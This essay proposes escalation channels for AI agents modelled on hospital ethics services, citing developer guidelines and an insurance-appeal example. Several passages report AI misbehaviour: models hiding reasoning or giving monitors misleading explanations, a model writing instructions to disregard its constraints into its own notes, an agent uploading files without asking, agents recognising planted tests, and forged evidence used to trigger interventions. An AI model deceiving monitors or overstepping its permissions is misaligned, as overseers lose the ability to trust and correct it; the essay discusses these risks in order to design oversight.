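Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a document on how their models should behave, and both include guidance on when a model should stop and ask. Usually the model would be asking the person who gave it the instruction, and that person may be part of the problem. Hospitals set up ethics services so that a nurse in that position could call someone other than the attending physician.

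### What the developers' documents provide

When Anthropic published its constitution for Claude in January 2026, it called the document a crucial part of training but warned that the model's outputs might not always live up to it (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026).

Anthropic wants Claude to raise concerns before it starts a task, because half-finished work can do more harm than finishing or never starting. It compares Claude to a surgeon, who should decline an operation she has doubts about rather than stop partway through. If Claude has good reason to depart from what an operator or user wants, it should take the most cautious step available, such as voicing the concern or declining to continue. But Anthropic also lists needless check-ins on simple tasks, excessive warnings and refusals based on unlikely harms as possible faults.

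The advice about timing is hard to follow in long tasks. An agent settling 400 insurance appeals can't know at the start that the rule won't fit the patient in appeal 212. It can still raise the concern before it acts on that appeal and carry on with the others.

Whether a check-in is worthwhile depends on how likely the answer is to change what the agent does, and how much harm that would prevent. Suppose a reviewer has a 1 in 200 chance of reversing a decision that would wrongly cost someone $20,000. Asking is then worth about $100 on average, which probably justifies ten minutes of the reviewer's time. Many moral harms don't have a price, but a small chance of a serious mistake can still be worth an interruption.

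Anthropic also promises to try to develop means for Claude to "flag disagreement with us". So far it asks current models for feedback on the constitution, and it hopes to build more formal mechanisms. Such feedback resembles an ethics committee's policy work more than a consultation, since it comes too late to help with a particular case. Anthropic's employees have more options: an emergency alert system for potentially harmful uses of its services, a general forum for safety suggestions, and an anonymous channel for reporting possible breaches of its safety policy.

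OpenAI relies more on ranking. In the October edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) puts its own fixed rules first, then rules it can adjust, then instructions from an application's developer, then the user's instructions, and finally default guidelines. The model should ask clarifying questions when a wrong guess about the user's goal would matter. OpenAI gives the example of a model that deletes all of a user's files when asked to clean up the desktop. If two of the fixed rules conflict, the model should default to inaction.

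When an AI system's rules conflict, doing nothing is often a sensible temporary response. But unless someone learns of the conflict, nobody will decide the case, and inaction will become the outcome by default.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on a view of what is good for society, because training them that way would mean OpenAI was ruling on morality at a very broad level. This is a good argument against letting a model settle hard moral cases alone. It is also an argument for escalating them to people outside the company, because a panel of OpenAI's own staff would have the same problem.

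### Who stands where

The AI agent is in the position of the nurse or junior doctor who calls the ethics service. The company that deploys the agent (the operator) and the user who gives it a task are often in the attending physician's position. The person affected by the task is in the patient's position.

| In the hospital | With an AI agent | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse or doctor who calls | The agent | It has no license or legal responsibility, and thousands of copies may be running |
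| Attending physician | The operator or user | They write the agent's instructions, perhaps including when to refer |
| Patient or surrogate | The person affected | They may never talk to the agent or know that it exists |
| Ethics consultant | The reviewer | The reviewer works mainly from files |

The biggest difference from a hospital is that the patient may have no authority over the decision. Hospital patients or their surrogates can usually refuse treatment that every doctor recommends. Anthropic distinguishes Claude's principals, whose instructions Claude should give weight to, from people whose interests it should consider. In the insurance example, the insurer is a principal, while the patient may only be in the second group. A procedure copied from hospitals without the patient's authority would lose much of what makes it defensible, so an AI escalation channel needs someone whose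 job is to find out what the affected person wants.

The channel also has to send cases to the right people. A question about a user's own files should go to that user. But if the agent doubts an operator's rule, only the operator's staff can explain it, and they are also a party to the dispute. Anthropic discusses an extreme case in which Claude, during a task, finds evidence that the operator is running a massive financial fraud. It advises caution, partly because there may be an innocent explanation Claude doesn't know about, or someone else may already be investigating.

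Reviewers outside the operator's company would be useful here, because the agent could send them the evidence without first deciding whether it proved anything. But doing so would also share the operator's confidential records. Hospital consultants rarely face this problem, because they usually belong to the institution that holds the patient's records. An AI developer would have to settle it in the contract with the operator before any case arose.

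### Where the comparison fails

Suppose one nurse in ten would fail to recognize a certain kind of case as a moral question. If 200 different nurses each see one such case in a year, about 180 of them will notice the question. If an AI model has a one-in-ten chance of the same blind spot, the expected number of missed cases is still 20, but the model will miss either all 200 or none, because every copy has the same training. This exaggerates a little, since copies of a model can respond differently to different wording. But a hospital learns about a new kind of problem from the nurses who notice it, and an escalation channel may never receive an example if the model has a blind spot.

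Anthropic urges caution partly because Claude's errors can repeat across conversations. But corrections also spread, since a developer can change every copy of a model at once, whereas San Diego's consultants couldn't easily tell thousands of nurses that the ethics service existed.

The agent may also describe the case badly. The bus driver's nurse did this when she said that his wife was in denial, but the consultant could see the nurse, the ward and the wife. Deliberate concealment would be worse. Business Standard's *AI safety debate intensifies as researchers warn of risks, UN seeks rules* repeats a claim by Axios's sources that certain unreleased models inside AI companies appeared to hide how they reasoned, or gave the people monitoring them explanations that were acceptable but misleading. The sources are unnamed and the models unreleased, so the claim is weak evidence of how often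 this happens. It is still enough reason to give reviewers the original documents and a log that the agent can't edit, not just the agent's summary.

An agent's own notes may not be a neutral record either. NPR's *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) reports that one of six cases OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 involved an unreleased research model that inserted instructions to disregard its normal constraints into its own notes.

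Anthropic warns that someone might feed Claude false evidence to provoke a harmful intervention. A channel that pauses work while a case is reviewed gives people another reason to try this. For example, a company could send a competitor's purchasing agent forged documents about child labor at a supplier's factory, so that the agent refers the case and withholds the supplier's payments for a week. Reviewers should be able to end a pause quickly when the evidence looks planted, and should check for multiple referrals that rely on the same document.

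Finally, reviewers of an AI agent's case have no bedside to visit. The bus driver's wife, his brother and a neurologist told the consultant much that wasn't in the chart. Reviewers can often phone someone too, but this is harder when the people affected are numerous or unknown, such as everyone who will apply for an apartment under a screening rule. An advocate for tenants would then be a better source than any one applicant, though she could be wrong about what applicants want.

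### What a day's referrals would cost

A widely used AI system could refer far more cases than any hospital ethics service handles. If it carried out one million tasks a day and referred one in a thousand, it would produce 1,000 cases a day, or 365,000 a year. That is more than five times the 68,000 consultations a year at all US general hospitals combined.

| Assumption | Cases a day | Staff hours a day |
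|---|---|---|
| Every case takes two hours | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 95% take one reviewer ten minutes; 5% take three people two hours each | 1,000 | 458 |
| The same, but 10% go to three people | 1,000 | 750 |
| 95% and 5% again, but the agent refers 1% of tasks | 10,000 | 4,583 |

In the second row, first reviewers spend 950 × 10 minutes, or about 158 hours, and panels spend 50 × 3 × 2 = 300 hours. At eight hours a day, that is about 57 full-time people instead of 250. The panels handle a twentieth of the cases but account for almost two-thirds of the time, so managers who wanted to save money would press first reviewers to escalate fewer cases.

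A ten-minute review is also very different from a hospital ethics consultation, which the VA expects to take several person-hours even when the case is straightforward. In ten minutes, a reviewer can apply an existing answer, but she can't find out what a stranger would have wanted. The 458-hour figure is realistic only if most referrals repeat earlier ones.

Many escalated cases would probably share a cause, because thousands of copies of an AI system will run into the same badly worded rule. If 300 cases in one day concern the same clause in one operator's instructions, a panel could answer them together. A mistake in that answer would affect 300 people, so it deserves more time than a ruling on a single case.

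A developer can also reduce referrals by training the model to ask less often, which may be cheaper than hiring reviewers. Hospitals can discourage calls too, but less precisely. A fall in referrals would then be even harder to interpret than a hospital's low caseload, because the model's judgment could have improved or it could only have learned not to ask.

### One case, from intake to appeal

For example, an AI agent that handles insurance appeals might have instructions to reject one from a 61-year-old woman with motor neuron disease who breathes through a tube in her neck. A nurse comes at night to keep the tube clear, but the nursing will stop on Friday. The insurer ends home nursing after 90 days unless the records show measurable improvement. This woman will never improve, and the rule's drafters were thinking of people recovering from surgery.

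The agent opens a referral instead. The intake form has fields for the moral question, the facts and their sources, the people affected, what the agent would do without an answer, what nobody could undo afterward, and what the agent couldn't check. The agent writes that the rule requires it to end the nursing but doesn't seem meant for a patient who needs care to stay alive at home. The system attaches the original records and the log.

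While the agent waits, it holds the rejection letter and works on other appeals, and the nursing continues. The insurer may pay for some nights of nursing that it didn't owe. If the nursing stopped, the woman could choke, and no later ruling could reverse that. OpenAI asks its models to weigh similar considerations when actions have side effects, such as favoring reversible approaches and avoiding bad surprises. Someone also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Here the nursing continues past the deadline and the case goes to a named manager at the insurer. If the nursing stopped automatically, a slow reviewer could end the patient's care without reading her file.

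The first reviewer opens the case within an hour. She can apply an earlier ruling, ask the agent for missing facts, or send the case to a panel. She finds no earlier ruling on the 90-day rule, but she does find 40 other patients with incurable conditions who would soon lose their nursing under the rule. She extends the hold to all 41 patients and sends the question to a panel.

The panel has three members. One has worked as a home nurse, one knows the insurer's rules, and one is a patient advocate with no connection to the insurer. The advocate phones the patient's daughter, who explains that her mother can still answer questions by moving her eyes. The former nurse calls the night nurse and learns that the tube has blocked four times in the past month. Neither fact was in the file. The advocate then asks the patient, through her daughter, and the patient says she wants to stay at home.

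The panel rules that the agent may not use the improvement test to end nursing that prevents serious decline. In two paragraphs of reasons, it explains that the test fits recovering patients and that the ruling depends on current evidence of need, so the agent should refer the case again if the tube stops needing attention. The member who knows the insurer's rules adds a dissent because she thinks the insurer should limit the hours. The panel sends the reasons to the agent, the insurer and the patient. For the other 40 patients, the agent has to check whether the nursing prevents serious decline and refer the cases where it can't tell.

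Anyone who knows about a decision can appeal it, but the patient first has to learn that it was made. In June 2026, Anthropic faced criticism for quietly downgrading certain requests made to its most capable model. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company agreed to tell users when it rejects or downgrades a request over national security concerns. A patient has at least as strong a claim to be told about an insurance decision.

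Both the insurer and the patient can appeal to reviewers who weren't on the panel, and the nursing continues during the appeal. The agent can send new facts, but unlike British researchers whose study has been refused, it can't resubmit the same case in the hope of reaching a more lenient reviewer.

If panels keep ruling against the same rule, the insurer should change it. OpenAI compares its Model Spec to a constitution that also needs case law, and says a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final changes. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi points out that Anthropic's document doesn't state who must approve changes to it. He suggests that Anthropic commit to consulting the document's main author and the latest Claude model on every change, and to saying so publicly if it overrides either of them. An escalation channel would give both companies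 a steady supply of cases their documents handled badly, but someone needs the authority to act on them.

### Judging each feature

The human evidence varies a great deal in strength, and some of the best-supported findings are about what goes wrong.

| Feature | Verdict | Main evidence from people | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Copy, and extend to the people affected | San Diego nurses held back when they expected the attending to disagree | Moderate, with a low reply rate |
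| Mandatory triggers | Copy where software can detect the trigger | Kaohsiung's rule brought in many cases without open conflict | Moderate on which cases arrive, weak on benefit |
| Two-stage handling | Change, so that the first reviewer can settle cases | English ethics officers saved no measurable time | Moderate, from one nonrandomized test |
| Advisory force | Avoid for the agent, keep for the operator | Some ethicists hold back to keep physicians' goodwill | Weak, from interviews |
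| Mixed membership | Copy | Consultants' personal preferences influenced their advice | Weak and indirect |
| Outside members | Copy and strengthen | Texas hospitals choose the committees that judge disputes with their own doctors | Weak, mainly an argument about incentives |
| Duplicate review | Avoid as routine, use for spot checks | Twelve committees split nine to three over one trial | Strong that panels disagree |
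| Outcome audit | Change what it measures | Trials counted shorter stays as a success | Strong that this measure misleads |

Open access means the agent can refer a case without the operator's permission. The San Diego nurses show that a formal right isn't enough if people are afraid to use it, and training can deter an AI agent in a similar way. If operators give low ratings to agents that question their rules, and the developer trains the next version on those ratings, that version will refer fewer cases, even if nobody intended this. Developers should keep ratings from parties to a referral out of training, and use the reviewers' assessment to judge whether the referral was needless. The people affected should also be able to use the channel, since they may notice a mistake that every copy of the agent misses.

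Mandatory triggers make up for some of those blind spots, but only if something other than the agent checks for them. In another case from OpenAI's disclosure, an agent uploaded files to the internet to obtain a browser citation, without asking the user. A rule to ask when an action might be inappropriate would have depended on the agent's judgment, which had failed. Software can detect an upload to an outside address, the deletion of records without a backup, or a letter that ends someone's care, and stop the action until a person approves. The list of triggers should be short, because reviewers will learn to approve without reading if a trigger fires 10,000 times a day.

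At this volume, an AI channel needs two stages of review. English committees often didn't rely on the ethics officers' work, so the first reviewer should have the authority to close a case. Other reviewers should reread a random sample of the closed cases, because otherwise nobody would catch the first reviewer's mistakes.

The panel's ruling should bind the agent, not just advise it, because an agent that could ignore the advice would be able to settle the case alone, which it was not supposed to do. The ruling need not bind the operator. If the insurer's manager still thinks the nursing should end, she can end it herself, under her own name and with her reasons on record. This keeps the decision with a person who can be held responsible for it, and the patient can then complain to a regulator or a court. Managers may sign whatever they receive, so the channel should publish how often operators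 depart from rulings.

The case for mixed membership rests mostly on common sense. In the insurance example, the former nurse knew to ask how often the tube blocked, and the advocate knew to ask the patient. No trial described earlier tested whether mixed panels give better advice than panels of specialists. Three members are too few to represent everyone, so the channel should choose them to suit each case instead of using one standing panel.

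Outside members matter more here than in hospitals, because a hospital consultant at least works for an institution with duties to the patient. A developer's reviewers work for a company that earns money from operators, and an operator's reviewers work for the party whose rule is in question. American research boards can act without an outside member present, but the panel shouldn't be able to rule on an operator's conduct without one. The operator shouldn't choose or pay that member. A levy on all operators could cover the cost, so that no operator could punish a panel by taking its business elsewhere, as sponsors can with commercial research boards.

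An AI escalation channel could check how consistent its panels are by sending a small sample of cases to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's answer. Sending every case to several panels would multiply the staff hours and leave somebody to choose between their answers. Sampling five of the 50 panel cases each day would add 30 staff hours a day and produce about 150 pairs of answers a month. The most useful figure would be how often one panel allows something the other forbids. Frequent disagreement about facts would mean that panels need better files. Disagreement about values might be reasonable, but operators and the people affected should know about it.

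An outcome audit has to include the cases the agent never referred. Random sampling works badly for this. Suppose that one unreferred task in a thousand should have gone to a reviewer. The agent would miss nearly 1,000 cases a day, about as many as it refers, but a random sample of 200 tasks a day would find only about one every five days. Reviewers would find more by sampling mainly from tasks with irreversible actions or consequences for outsiders.

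Planted cases are another good way to test reviewers, as the invented gel study showed with commercial research boards. A developer could test both agents and reviewers this way, with invented tasks that an agent clearly ought to refer and invented referrals that a reviewer clearly ought to refuse. Anthropic wants Claude to behave the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested, but an agent that can recognize planted cases might handle them better than real ones. Auditors should therefore base the planted tasks closely on real ones.

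The audit should check whether reviewers found out what the affected person wanted, and whether their reasons still look sound to outside readers who know what happened later. Rewarding a short queue or few stopped tasks would be as misleading as counting a shorter hospital stay as a success.

### AI models as ethics advisers

Human reviewers are slow and expensive, so developers will be tempted to replace them with AI models. In one design, several models take roles such as nurse, lawyer and disability advocate, debate the case and vote. They could answer in seconds at any hour, however many cases came in.

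How much the extra models add depends on whether they make different mistakes. Take a question with a right answer, such as whether a rule covers a particular patient, and suppose each of three models gets it right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90% of the time:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

If three copies of a model that is right 80% of the time always make the same mistakes, their majority vote is also right 80% of the time. If they give the same answer in three-quarters of cases and answer independently in the rest, the majority is right about 82% of the time. Human panels have this problem too, since doctors from the same unit may share a view, but it is likely to be worse among copies of one model. Giving the copies different roles won't solve it, because the one playing the nurse has the same training as the one playing the lawyer, and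 neither has any information from the actual night nurse. Models from different developers might share fewer errors, and a developer could measure this by giving them the same cases.

Moral questions raise a further problem because there is often no accepted answer to check the vote against. A debate between models would produce a fluent record even if the reasoning was unsound. If some models can write misleading explanations that satisfy their monitors, agreement between three of them is weak evidence that their stated reasons are the real ones. A binding vote by models would also be what OpenAI says it wants to avoid, since the models' values would come from whoever trained them.

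AI models could support human reviewers by searching earlier rulings, listing missing facts, and grouping referrals that raise the same question. When a first reviewer works alone, a model could also raise objections to her answer. She should write down a provisional answer before reading the objections, or she may start to defer to the model as some ethics consultants defer to physicians. The channel could then track how often she changes her answer after reading them, and whether outside readers think the change was an improvement.

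Another design separates moral limits from the agent's other work. People write down the reasons that apply in a setting and which reasons outweigh which. A separate program uses this list to work out which actions are permissible and blocks the rest. People can correct the list, and anyone who objects to a result can point to the reason behind it, which is an advantage over a neural network whose reasons are hard to inspect. But unless someone adds a referral step, nobody looks at an individual case before the program allows or blocks the action.

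The program should at least refer a case when two reasons conflict and the list doesn't rank them. This would not have helped the woman with motor neuron disease, because the insurer's rule applied to her case without any conflict. A program that followed the insurer's list would have let the rejection letter go out. A reviewer would have seen the problem in the night nurse's notes, but only if something had sent the reviewer the case.
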